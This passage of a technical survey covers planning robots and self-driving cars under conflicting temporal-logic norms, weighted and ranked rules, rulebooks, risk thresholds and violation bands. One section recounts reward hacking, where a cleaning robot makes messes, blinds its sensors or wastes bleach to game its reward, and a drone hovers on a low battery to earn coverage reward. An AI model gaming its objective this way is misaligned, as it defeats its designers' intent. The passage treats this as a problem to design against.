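Designers can also set a minimum probability of satisfying the formula. In *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023) consider a warehouse robot that has to avoid hazards, carry out inspections and return to a charger when its battery is low. Their method maximizes a reward, for example for saving fuel, while keeping the probability above this minimum. The designer doesn't have to say how much fuel avoiding a hazard is worth. But if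 the minimum is 95%, the robot may accept up to a 5% chance of violating the formula to save a little fuel.

The probability of success can't be used to rank policies when it is zero for all of them. If every trip to the kitchen carries at least a 1% risk of slipping, the chance of 100 safe trips is at most 37%, and the chance of an endless series of safe trips is zero, whether the robot is careful or reckless.

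### When duties conflict

A real cleaning robot can't keep every room clean at all times, because people make messes and its battery runs down. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) look for a way to choose sensibly when a robot can't obey all of its norms.

They first explain why standard deontic logic is unsuitable. Two obligations conflict if the robot can't fulfil both:

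$$\text{Conflict}(\varphi,\psi) \;\leftrightarrow\; O\varphi \wedge O\psi \wedge \neg\Diamond(\varphi\wedge\psi)$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that". Suppose the robot ought to clean the rug now and also ought to recharge now, but can't do both at once. On the usual principles, it ought to do both. Whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, and anything follows from an impossibility. So the robot ought to throw the rug out of the window, and it also ought not to. In this *normative explosion*, one conflict makes everything obligatory, so the logic no longer gives any guidance.

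Logicians can prevent the explosion by weakening one of these principles, but each seems reasonable by itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz have the robot work out the best it can do in its situation instead of deriving its duties from one another. The robot may break a weaker norm when it conflicts with a stronger one. If two norms have equal priority or nobody has ranked them, the robot uses numerical weights to choose between them.

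That is how they introduce the idea, with weights only as a supplement to a ranking. The planner they built uses weights for everything.

### Four norms and what they cost

The simulated robot looks after two rooms. Vacuuming removes one unit of dirt from a mess and uses two units of battery. Waiting at the dock restores three units. At each step, the person in the simulation has a 12.5% chance of moving to the other room and a 20% chance of making a mess. The robot also has ten units of "health", which it loses by vacuuming up harmful things and can't get back.

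Each norm consists of an LTL formula and a weight:

| Norm | Formula, slightly simplified | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| N1: keep all rooms clean | $\mathbf{G}\,\textit{roomsClean}$ | 1 |
| N2: don't get damaged | $\mathbf{G}\neg\textit{robotDamaged}$ | 200 |
| N3: don't injure people or let them be injured | $\mathbf{G}\neg\textit{injured}$, for every person | 40,000 |
| N4: don't talk to people while they are speaking | $\mathbf{G}(\neg\textit{talk}\;\mathbf{U}\;\neg\textit{talking})$, for every person | 5 |

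Under plain LTL, one dirty step would break N1 for good. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot *suspend* a norm for a step. The norm's automaton ignores that step and stays in the same state, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The total for one norm is its *violation cost*:

$$\text{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, w\, k_t$$

In this formula, $w$ is the weight, and $k_t$ is 1 if the robot suspends the norm at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 in the simulations, so later violations count slightly less. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) also describes this as deleting steps from the record. The program deletes as few steps as possible for the rest to satisfy the norm, and adds a penalty for each deleted step. If the floor is dirty for the first three steps, the penalty for N1 is $1 + 0.99 + 0.9801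 = 2.9701$.

The planner combines the model of the rooms with one automaton for each norm, and each action in the combined model includes a decision to keep or suspend each norm. The planner then uses value iteration, a standard method that improves estimates of the lowest expected penalty from each state until they settle, and picks the actions that achieve that penalty. After each step, the robot recalculates which past steps to suspend for the lowest penalty. This matters when something unlikely happens, because a suspension that made sense earlier may no longer fit the best way to continue.

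Each norm is explicit and has a clear test of whether the robot has kept it. But the robot chooses its actions using a numerical total. Negating the violation cost gives an ordinary discounted reward on the combined model.

### A puddle, broken glass and a phone call

Kasenberg and Scheutz ran four scenarios.

| Scenario | Norms | Options and their violation costs | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
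| Ordinary cleaning | N1 | Recharge now and then, or run flat and never clean again | Cleans for as long as it can, then recharges |
| A puddle that would damage the robot | N1, N2 | Wait three steps for it to dry (2.97) or vacuum it up (200) | Waits, and cleans the other room if necessary |
| Broken glass | N1 to N3 | Leave it for one step (at least 5,001) or vacuum it up (200) | Vacuums it up and damages itself |
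| Broken glass, with the person on the phone | N1 to N4 | Warn the person and leave the glass (103.96) or vacuum it up (200) | Interrupts the call |

The 5,001 consists of 1 for the dirty floor and 5,000 for a 12.5% chance of an injury with a penalty of 40,000. In the last scenario, the robot takes one step to reach the person, who has an 80% chance of still being on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting is therefore $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 = 3.96$. The other 100 points are for leaving the glass on the floor forever.

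An endless series of dirty steps adds up to a penalty of only 100 points because the discount factor is 0.99 and $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. With a discount factor of 0.999, the penalty would be 1,000. Warning the person and leaving the glass would then be worse than vacuuming it up, so the robot would damage itself even though no norm or weight had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that whether future wrongs should count for less is debatable. They also considered minimizing the average penalty per step over an unlimited time, but then a temporary violation wouldn't count at all, however serious it was.

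The weights also imply trade-offs that few people would accept if they saw them written out. An injury carries the same penalty as 200 steps of damage to the robot. A one-off 0.4% risk of injury has an expected penalty of 160 points, so the robot would accept that risk to avoid 200 points of damage. Because the penalty applies per step, injuring three people in the same step would add no more than injuring one. This didn't matter in the simulation because it had only one person.

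The weights could come from observation instead of guesswork. Kasenberg describes an algorithm that searches for the weights that best explain an agent's observed behavior.

Kasenberg reports that the robots' behavior matched the researchers' intuitions about what was right. This match shows that the planner can turn sensible weights into sensible actions, but it is weak evidence that the weights are sensible, because the same researchers chose them, designed the scenarios and judged the results.

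The method also becomes impractical with more than a few norms. Each physical action has 16 possible combinations of "keep" and "suspend" with four norms, and over a million with 20. The planner also needs to know the exact probability of every outcome, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

### Priorities that no number of small gains can outweigh

In later work, the group added a ranking. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, describe a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It has enough money for only one of them, but it could walk out without paying. It has two rules:

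$$\langle o\rangle.\,\mathbf{G}\neg(\textit{leave} \wedge \textit{holding}(o) \wedge \neg\textit{bought}(o))$$

$$\langle o\rangle.\,\mathbf{F}(\textit{leave} \wedge \textit{holding}(o))$$

The formulas mean "never leave the store with something you haven't bought" and "leave the store with as many things as possible". The symbol $\langle o\rangle$ makes the planner count violations separately for each object, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one. This corrects the problem with the three injured people. The rule against stealing has priority 1 and the shopping rule has priority 0. The robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

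Each rule also has a weight, but weights matter only between rules with the same priority. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) calls them the "exchange rate" between such rules. If the robot has to choose between satisfying one rule and two others at the same level, it satisfies the single rule only if that rule's weight is greater than the other two combined. Between priority levels, the order is lexicographic.

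Suppose the shopping robot could bring home 300 more paid-for items by stealing a cart. With a weight of 200 on avoiding theft and 1 on each item, it would steal the cart. If avoiding theft had strict priority over bringing home items, it wouldn't, even for 3,000 items.

Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that weights could achieve the same thing if the higher rule weighed more than all the lower ones together. They still use priorities because these are easier for people to specify and show which rules, such as moral norms, a designer is unwilling to trade off. A designer also may not know how many objects the robot will encounter, and so can't calculate a weight that is sure to be large enough.

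Ranking has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. The 2020 planner applies the lexicographic order to its estimates of how well each policy will satisfy the rules. If "don't injure anyone" came first, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of injury would outweigh any amount of cleaning. Because a strictly ranked planner can't accept any risk of injury that it could reduce, the robot might never leave its dock. The weighted planner does accept risks, including some that it shouldn't.

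The 2020 planner also no longer counts the steps for which the robot breaks a rule, only whether the rule is broken. This suits a rule against theft, but it wouldn't suit N1, "always keep the rooms clean". The first mess would break N1 permanently, so the rule would give the robot no further reason to clean. Similarly, Boutilier's robot had no reason to be quiet once it was late. The planner also excludes formulas such as $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\textit{kitchen}$, because no finite stretch of behavior can determine whether the robot has satisfied them.

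The shopping robot can explain its choices. If the user asks why it didn't bring everything, the program works out what would have happened if it had and compares that with what it did. The robot answers that it could have brought everything, but only by breaking a more important rule, which it can name if asked. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, it says that buying the watch would have been just as good. A system that stored only a total score for each plan could report that one plan scored higher, but not which rule made the difference.

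Priorities that users can inspect can still be wrong. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), users can add norms in plain English, and the newest norm outranks all earlier ones. If a user forbade theft and then ordered the robot to leave with everything, the robot would therefore steal. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest having the robot show what it would do with the new norm at different priorities, and making some moral norms impossible to remove.

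The explanations also require a deterministic environment, and the planner is still slow. On a poster about the 2020 work, Kasenberg and colleagues describe the planner as impractical for nontrivial domains.

### The robot that makes a mess in order to clean it up

Some researchers took the opposite route and used formulas to produce better rewards. They started from a well-known problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward for every mess it cleans up, and may therefore make messes on purpose. If the designer instead rewards it for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes. If the reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it might pour bleach down the drain. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. An August 2026 passage in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still calls it "a practical daily issue" and gives the example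 of a drone that earns a reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

In December 2016, Li, Vasile and Belta, in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, proposed writing the task as a formula and calculating the reward from it. A formula that is only true or false gives a learning robot little to go on, since a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. They therefore used a *robustness score*, which measures how far a course of events is from breaking or satisfying the formula. The score follows a few rules:

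- For a condition such as $s < 10$, the score is the margin, $10 - s$.
- For "not", the score changes its sign.
- For "and", the score is the lower of the two scores, and for "or" it is the higher.
- For "always", it is the lowest score at any step, and for "eventually" it is the highest.

In one example, the formula is $\mathbf{F}(s<10)$, and $s$ is 11 at the first step and 5 at the second. The margins, $10-s$, are −1 and 5, and the score is the larger of the two, 5. The formula is true if the score is positive and false if it is negative.

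For the cleaning robot, let $m$ be the number of messes on the floor and use the formula $\mathbf{G}(m < 0.5)$. A robot that leaves a clean floor alone scores 0.5, while one that makes a mess and cleans it up scores −0.5, because its worst moment determines the score. The robot gains nothing from creating work because the formula describes a clean floor, not the act of cleaning. A robot that had to satisfy "eventually clean up a mess" would still have a reason to make one. If $m$ counted only the messes the robot could see, the robot could also avoid a low score by blocking its sensors.

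Li and colleagues tested their scores on a simulated three-joint arm that had to reach a goal and stay there without touching two obstacles, and on a harder task with several goals in sequence. The arm learned faster than with two kinds of handmade reward, and its final policies had higher robustness scores. But their method was designed to maximize that score, so judging the results by a separate standard would have made the comparison more convincing. They also taught a real Baxter robot to place a slice of toast.

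The robustness score turns a yes-or-no goal back into a number, and that number can introduce an unintended trade-off. Suppose a robot has to stay more than 1 metre from people and keep its battery above 20%. It is 1.5 metres away and has 60% charge, so the margins are 0.5 and 40. The score is the lower of these, 0.5, so the robot can raise it only by moving further away. If the programmer measures the distance in centimetres, the margins are 50 and 40, and the robot can raise its score only by charging. The requirements are the same in both cases, but the units determine which margin the robot tries to increase. Other learning agents get a fixed penalty for each formula they break, which avoids the units problem but requires someone to choose the penalties.

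### The method in 2026

Robustness scores are now a standard tool. Tumova and colleagues divide planning from formulas into three kinds of problem, and numbers play a different part in each:

| Problem | What the planner looks for | Where numbers come in |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Any plan that is guaranteed to satisfy the formula | Not in the choice between plans |
| Constrained optimization | The best plan among those that satisfy the formula | Time, energy or another cost |
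| Optimal satisfaction | The plan that satisfies the formula to the highest degree | The degree of satisfaction itself |

Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot faced the last kind of problem. When no plan works, designers who don't want to measure degrees of violation can instead revise the formula, add assumptions about the environment or give the robot new skills. Some self-driving cars use ranked rules to decide which requirement to give up first.

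Writing the formulas has become easier. Programs can learn them from examples of good and bad behavior, and language models can translate ordinary sentences into temporal logic, in some cases with guarantees that the translation is correct. Researchers have used LTL for tasks such as rearranging objects, scooping soup and wiping surfaces.

Finding a plan is still hard. In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, although it is usually much smaller in practice. The problem is harder when outcomes are random or when sensors show the robot only part of its surroundings. Many planners therefore allow only certain kinds of formula, plan a short distance ahead or search only part of the product. These shortcuts often weaken the guarantee that the planner will find a plan if one exists.

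Any guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. If the map omits a patch of epoxy, the robot may drive onto it even though the planner has proved that the robot will avoid epoxy. One response is to calculate how wrong the model can be before the guarantee fails. Verhagen and colleagues did this in 2024 for a small underwater vehicle. The exact strength of the currents was unknown, so their program calculated the largest disturbance under which the vehicle could still satisfy its formula, and a way of steering that would achieve this. The crew can compare that limit with the conditions at sea and decide whether to launch. In one example, the vehicle had to stay inside a certain area from time 7 to time 8. The route with the best ordinary robustness score was not the one that could withstand the strongest disturbance.

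## Self-driving cars that follow ranked rules

When no plan satisfies every requirement, a robot has to violate at least one, and a self-driving car may have only a fraction of a second to choose which. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy handled this in the cars it was developing. Its engineers wrote the requirements as a *rulebook*, a set of rules with an order of priority. The rules often conflict because they come from traffic law, ethics, local driving customs and the limits of the car's computers.

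The company's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### Scoring how badly a trajectory breaks a rule

A rulebook compares whole *trajectories*, which here include the movements of the car and everyone else on the road. A rule $r$ gives each trajectory $x$ a *violation score* $r(x)$, which is zero if the trajectory fully complies and higher for worse violations.

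The designer has to decide what "worse" means. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and a car can overtake a tractor either by driving at 50 km/h for 10 seconds or at 90 km/h for 2 seconds. Censi and colleagues discuss three ways to score a speed limit, and they rank these options differently:

| Score | 50 km/h for 10 seconds | 90 km/h for 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any speeding | 1 | 1 |
| Seconds above the limit | 10 | 2 |
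| Seconds above the limit × highest excess speed | 50 | 90 |

They advise against a yes-or-no score because a car that had to speed for a good reason would then have no incentive to speed only briefly. For crashes that involve people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as it can even when it can't avoid a collision. A score can also come from a temporal logic formula or from a program that has learned how people drive.

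### When every trajectory breaks a rule

Censi and colleagues never treat a trajectory as infeasible if the car could physically drive it, however many rules it breaks. They do this because sometimes every possible outcome is terrible and the car must still act. In such cases, a hard constraint against collisions would leave the planner without a plan, as with the parcel robot in the crowd, but a rulebook still lets it look for the least bad trajectory.

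Engineers call this *minimum-violation planning*. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use it only as a fallback. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every requirement. If there is none, another program may try to repair the best attempt. The minimum-violation planner runs if that fails too. Because it breaks rules deliberately, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or a verification program approve its trajectory. Without approval, the car carries out an emergency maneuver that at least avoids a collision. This assumes that such a maneuver exists, but none does in the worst cases Censi and colleagues consider.

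### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

The priorities in a rulebook form a preorder. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the designer can leave their relation open. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y),$$

where $r' > r$ means that $r'$ has strictly higher priority. In other words, whenever $x$ breaks a rule more than $y$ does, $x$ must also break some higher-ranked rule less. Dastani and van der Torre's agent compared its unreached desires in much the same way, but a desire was either reached or not, whereas these rules have degrees.

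Two trajectories tie only if they have the same score on every rule. If the designer ranks every rule above or below every other, the comparison is lexicographic. Censi and colleagues also prove that the relation is transitive, so a car's preferences can't form a cycle. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$ and $y$ is at least as good as $z$, any rule that $x$ breaks more than $z$ leads to a higher rule on which two of the three trajectories differ. Because there are finitely many rules, repeating this step must eventually lead to a higher rule that $x$ breaks less than $z$.

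### Four ways to deal with an obstacle

In the paper's main example, an obstacle partly blocks the car's lane, and the car has four options. For simplicity, three of the rules have scores of 0 or 1.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
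| Cross the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| Cross it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The blockage rule has the highest priority and path length has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and the rulebook does not specify how they rank against each other.

Stopping is the worst option. The others are longer, and two of them cross the lane boundary, but only stopping breaks the blockage rule, which outranks everything else. The two paths that cross the boundary differ only in length, so the shorter one is better.

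Under the rulebook, squeezing past and crossing the boundary are incomparable. Squeezing past breaks the clearance rule. Only the blockage rule ranks higher, and it can't offset the violation because both trajectories satisfy it. Crossing the boundary breaks the lane rule, and no higher-ranked rule offsets that violation either. Squeezing past and the longer crossing are incomparable for the same reason.

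Incomparability is different from a tie, so a planner can't represent it by giving the trajectories equal scores. If squeezing past had the same score as both crossings, the two crossings would have the same score as each other, even though the shorter one is better.

Ranking lane keeping against clearance settles both pairs:

- With lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is squeezing past, the shorter crossing, the longer crossing and stopping.
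- With clearance above lane keeping, it is the shorter crossing, the longer crossing, squeezing past and stopping.

Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as an advantage, on the principle that "good specifications specify little". A regulator can leave open whatever it doesn't care about and let the manufacturer decide. The manufacturer must eventually fill the gaps, because nuTonomy's planner works with a complete order.

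They also tried both rankings in the planner of a Renault Zoe research car, using a clearance score that grows as the gap shrinks. When lane keeping ranked first, the planned path stayed in the lane but passed a stationary vehicle too closely. When clearance ranked first, the path crossed the lane boundary.

### What is qualitative about a rulebook

Each rule gives a trajectory a numerical score, but the car never converts scores from different ranks to a common scale. It only compares two trajectories' scores on the same rule, so it would make the same choices if a programmer measured clearance in centimeters instead of meters, or squared every lane-keeping score. By contrast, changing the units changed the behavior of a robot that combined distance and battery charge in one robustness score.

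The drawback of any strict ranking is that it is rigid. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, a car would pass a cyclist with 10 cm to spare rather than put a wheel 1 cm over the line. Designers can soften this by scoring the rules differently, for instance by ignoring the first few centimeters over the line, but then they have to choose that margin.

Exchange rates also remain within individual rules. The speeding score that multiplies time by excess speed treats 10 seconds at 5 km/h over the limit as equal to 2 seconds at 25 km/h over. Like a reward function, a rulebook doesn't show where such a rate came from, but it does limit the rate to one rule.

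### Changes that never reverse a preference

Traffic laws have much in common from one country to the next, so Censi and colleagues want designers to start from a shared rulebook and refine it. They permit three kinds of change:

- *Adding a priority* ranks one rule above another where the rulebook had left their relation open.
- *Merging* replaces two rules of equal rank with one. Its score can be a weighted sum of the old scores, or any other function that goes up whenever either score goes up.
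- *Adding a rule* is allowed only at the very bottom, below every existing rule.

They prove that if one trajectory was strictly better than another before any of these changes, it still is afterward.

Adding a priority leaves every existing priority in place, so if a trajectory's better performance on a higher-ranked rule outweighed its worse performance on another rule, it still does. When two rules merge, a trajectory can do worse on the new rule only if it did worse on at least one of the old ones, and better performance on a higher-ranked rule already outweighed that. A new rule at the bottom can only break ties. It can't change a strict preference, because the better trajectory already does better on some older rule, and every older rule outranks the new one.

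Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse or remove an existing preference. Suppose the longer path around the obstacle leaves more room than the clearance rule requires, and a designer adds a rule that rewards this extra room. If the new rule ranks above path length, the longer path becomes better than the shorter one, which reverses the old preference. If the designer doesn't rank the new rule against path length, the two paths become incomparable and the old preference disappears.

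This limits what a shared rulebook can contain. One of the paper's examples of a local rule is which side of the road to drive on. If the shared rulebook included path length, a local rule added at the bottom would rank below it, and the car would drive on the wrong side to shorten its path by a meter. Designers therefore have to either leave everything less important than the local rules out of the shared rulebook, or insert the local rules higher up and lose the guarantee.

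Merging also brings back exchange rates between rules. If clearance and lane keeping have equal rank but aren't merged, squeezing past and crossing the boundary are incomparable. If a designer merges them with a weight of 3 on clearance and 2 on lane keeping, squeezing past scores 3 and crossing scores 2, so the car takes the lower score and crosses. Swapping the weights reverses the choice. In another test with the Zoe's planner, Censi and colleagues merged a rule against changing lanes close to an intersection with a rule against sharp turns, and the path depended on the weight they gave to turning. Their theorem holds for any positive weights, so it can't be used to choose them.

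### Which car to hit

Who should set the priorities matters most when a crash is unavoidable. In another test, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead. One was in the car's own lane, driving the wrong way, and the other was in the opposite lane. Both were approaching at 1 m/s, while the car was traveling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². It needed about 12.9 m to stop, so it was going to hit one of them.

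The score for a collision was the car's expected speed at impact. When all collisions counted the same, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

There are two arguments for ranking crashes that are the car's fault as worse than crashes that are someone else's. A driver who keeps to the correct lane shouldn't suffer for another person's mistake, and people can predict a car that stays in its lane. But the ranking would apply at any speed, so the car would accept a 50 km/h crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a 5 km/h bump that was its own. The ranking would also reduce the manufacturer's legal liability, so there is good reason for someone other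 than the manufacturer to choose it.

Censi and colleagues think engineers shouldn't decide which rules a self-driving car follows or how they are ranked. They put human safety first and consider all other priorities open for discussion. They think national and global regulations should set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and manufacturers can decide the rest.

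Public debate about how to rank the rules wouldn't be enough, because the scores matter as much as the ranking. Suppose the public decides that harm to people comes first and fault second. If harm is scored as the energy transferred to human bodies, two crashes will almost never have the same score, so the rule about fault would hardly ever affect a decision. If the public wanted fault to count when two crashes are about equally harmful, someone would have to define how close the scores must be.

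### Why a rule needs an acceptable level of risk

The same difficulty is worse when the car can't predict what other drivers will do, because every maneuver then carries some risk of a collision. Suppose a car can merge onto a highway in two ways. The first has a collision risk of 0.0101, on some scale, and doesn't disturb anyone. The second has a risk of 0.0100 but forces the driver behind to brake as hard as possible. If avoiding collisions has the highest priority, the car chooses the second, because even a tiny difference in collision risk overrides every other rule. The cleaning robot that might never leave its dock had the same problem.

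Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, deals with this by giving each rule a *risk measure* and a *threshold* for how much risk is acceptable. The car now compares policies, since the same policy can lead to different trajectories depending on how others react. If $q_i(\pi)$ is the risk that policy $\pi$ poses for rule $i$, and $\gamma_i$ is the threshold, the *excess risk* is

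$$e_i(\pi) = \max\bigl(q_i(\pi) - \gamma_i,\ 0\bigr).$$

The rulebook compares policies by their excess risks the same way it compared trajectories by their violation scores. With a threshold of 0.015 for collisions, both ways of merging have an excess risk of zero, so the car uses the next rule to choose the maneuver that doesn't make anyone brake.

A risk measure summarizes many possible outcomes in one number. The average is the most familiar, but it can hide rare and severe outcomes. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. For example, suppose one policy makes the driver behind brake at 2 m/s² in each of 200 simulated merges, and another causes no braking in 180 merges but braking at 6 m/s² in the other 20. The second policy has a lower average (0.6 m/s² against 2 m/s²) but a higher CVaR over the worst 10% of merges (6 m/s²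 against 2 m/s²).

Calculations like these use the size of the scores as well as their order. Squaring a rule's scores changes nothing when outcomes are certain, but it can change which policy has the lower risk when they are uncertain. This is because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how to choose between gambles. Each rule therefore needs a meaningful numerical scale, although rules of different rank still can't be traded off against each other.

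### Merging onto a highway

Wongpiromsarn tested the method in a simulation. A car has 5 seconds to merge between two vehicles in the next lane. All three start at about 15 m/s (54 km/h), with one vehicle 45 m ahead and the other 35 m behind. The driver behind may react promptly (45% of cases), late (25%), weakly (20%) or not at all (10%). For each policy, the program simulates the same 200 combinations of reactions, starting positions and random disturbances.

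The search began with a smooth path that ignored the other vehicles. The table lists the rules from highest to lowest priority, with the excess risk before and after the search.

| Rule | Score | Risk measure | Threshold | Excess at start | Excess at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | How far two vehicles overlap | Average of the worst 5% | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Rear braking | Hardest braking by the vehicle behind | Average of the worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
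| Headway | Shortfall from a 3-second gap | Average of the worst 10% | 2.0 s | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | Uncomfortable acceleration, braking and turning | None needed | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With the starting path, the driver behind had to brake at 3.03 m/s² on average in the worst tenth of cases. The final path brought this below the threshold and was also more comfortable. This shows that the last-ranked rule can still have an effect once the rules above it meet their thresholds. It doesn't show that the method drives better than other planners, because the only comparison is with a path planned without accounting for traffic.

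The thresholds are quite permissive. The headway rule requires a gap of 3 seconds, but the car satisfies it even if the gap averages about 1 second in the worst tenth of cases. The collision rule uses the average overlap in the 10 worst of 200 simulations. If the vehicles overlapped by 15 cm in one simulation and didn't touch in the others, this average would be 1.5 cm, and the policy would count as fully acceptable. The score also doesn't account for the vehicles' speed at impact. A threshold solves the problem of tiny risks, but someone has to decide how many crashes are acceptable, and that decision should be debated publicly at least as much as the order of the rules.

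The program searches for a policy by dividing the eight-dimensional space of possible paths into boxes. It assumes a maximum rate at which risk can change from one path to another, so evaluating the path at the center of a box gives upper and lower limits on risk for the whole box. It discards boxes that can't contain a best path and divides the rest further. If it has to stop early, it returns the best path found so far and a limit on how far that path can fall short under each rule. In the merging test, Wongpiromsarn estimated the maximum rate of change from random samples, so these limits are only as reliable as the estimates.

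The search took 50.3 milliseconds on average, close to the target of 50 for a car that plans 20 times a second, and it found the final path within 22 milliseconds. These times exclude evaluating risk. The program requested about 370 risk evaluations per search, each with 200 simulations, so a single decision could require up to 74,000 simulated merges. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces the simulations. That would be faster, but the limits don't yet account for the network's errors.

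The test also merges two rules in a way that the theorem on merging rules doesn't cover. The rules about the gap in front and the gap behind have equal rank, and Wongpiromsarn merges them by taking the larger violation. A path with shortfalls of 1 second in front and 2.5 seconds behind would tie with a path with shortfalls of 2.4 and 2.5 seconds, although the first is clearly better. The comfort rule would break the tie, possibly in favor of the second path. A weighted sum would avoid this, but would let extra room in front make up for too little behind.

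### Sorting violations into bands

A threshold helps only if the car can meet it. When every policy exceeds the threshold for the top rule, the planner minimizes the excess, so even a tiny difference can again decide the choice. In an example from Halder and colleagues, two trajectories score 3.005 and 3.006 on a higher rule and 100 and 2 on a lower one. A strict ranking chooses the first because its score on the higher rule is 0.001 lower, even though it breaks the lower rule 50 times as badly.

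Their solution, from April 2026, is to sort each rule's violations into bands. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h is practically the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. The two small violations might go into one band and the large one into a higher band. The planner compares bands, so a lower-ranked rule counts whenever two trajectories are in the same band on every higher-ranked rule.

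In the main example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Its first priority is avoiding a collision, followed by making progress and then staying in the lane. Progress has bands numbered 0 to 6, and lane keeping has bands numbered 0 to 3.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Lane violation | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
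| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and doesn't pass | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined number is 32 times the collision band, plus 4 times the progress band, plus the lane band. The lane band is at most 3, so it can't outweigh a one-band difference in progress, which adds 4. Progress and lane keeping together add at most 27, so they can't outweigh a one-band difference in collision, which adds 32. Choosing the lowest number therefore gives the same result as comparing the bands in order of priority. This works because each rule has only a few possible scores.

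The bands change some decisions. A strict ranking would put the car that gets furthest ahead of the car that passes without returning, because it makes slightly more progress. With bands, both cars are in progress band 1, so the lane rule decides and the order reverses. Bands reduce the sensitivity to small differences but don't remove it. If a boundary lay between 3.005 and 3.006, the difference of 0.001 would still be decisive.

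Halder and colleagues measured how much the bands distort the result in a simplified problem that can be solved exactly with and without them. A point moves along a line, and each of eight ranked rules restricts its position at one moment. In one case with five bands per rule, the banded solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third rule when the strict solution couldn't. The extra violation averaged 0.9 per rule, with bands 2.5 wide. Over 10,000 random versions of the problem, the average extra violation fell considerably as they added more bands. But bands are meant to ignore differences that don't matter, so making them very narrow would bring the original problem back.

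The scores come from signal temporal logic. The usual robustness score depends only on the worst moment, so a car that briefly leaves its lane scores the same as one that moves equally far out and never returns. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts, with a numerical weight that sets how much duration counts compared with distance. This trade-off, like the one in the speeding score, is made within a single rule.

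### Searching for the best trajectory

Choosing from a list of four or five trajectories is easy, but a real car has infinitely many. *Lexicographic motion planning* usually handles the rules one at a time. The planner finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule, keeps it fixed, then does the same for each rule below it. Each rule requires another search with more constraints, which is slow if the scores take a long time to calculate.

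With bands, the planner needs only one search, for the trajectory with the lowest combined number. Halder and colleagues start from a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, try several hundred random variations and shift the sequence toward those that score well. They repeat this with smaller variations and keep the best trajectory found in any round. Because it tries a finite number of variations, the search can still miss the best possible trajectory.

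Applying the rules one at a time can also lead to a worse trajectory. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle equally safely on the left or the right, but passing on the right means crossing a solid line. A planner that at first considers only collisions may choose the right. When it then applies the lane rule, it can't gradually shift the path to the left, because the paths in between go through the obstacle.

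Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Descent*, avoid this by including all the rules from the start. Their planner minimizes a weighted sum and gradually reduces the weights of the lower-ranked rules, reducing the lowest-ranked fastest. For example, at step $k$ the weights of three rules could be $1$, $1/k$ and $1/k^2$. Early on, the lane rule has enough weight to steer the car to the left. Later, its weight is so small that it has hardly any effect when it conflicts with the rule against collisions.

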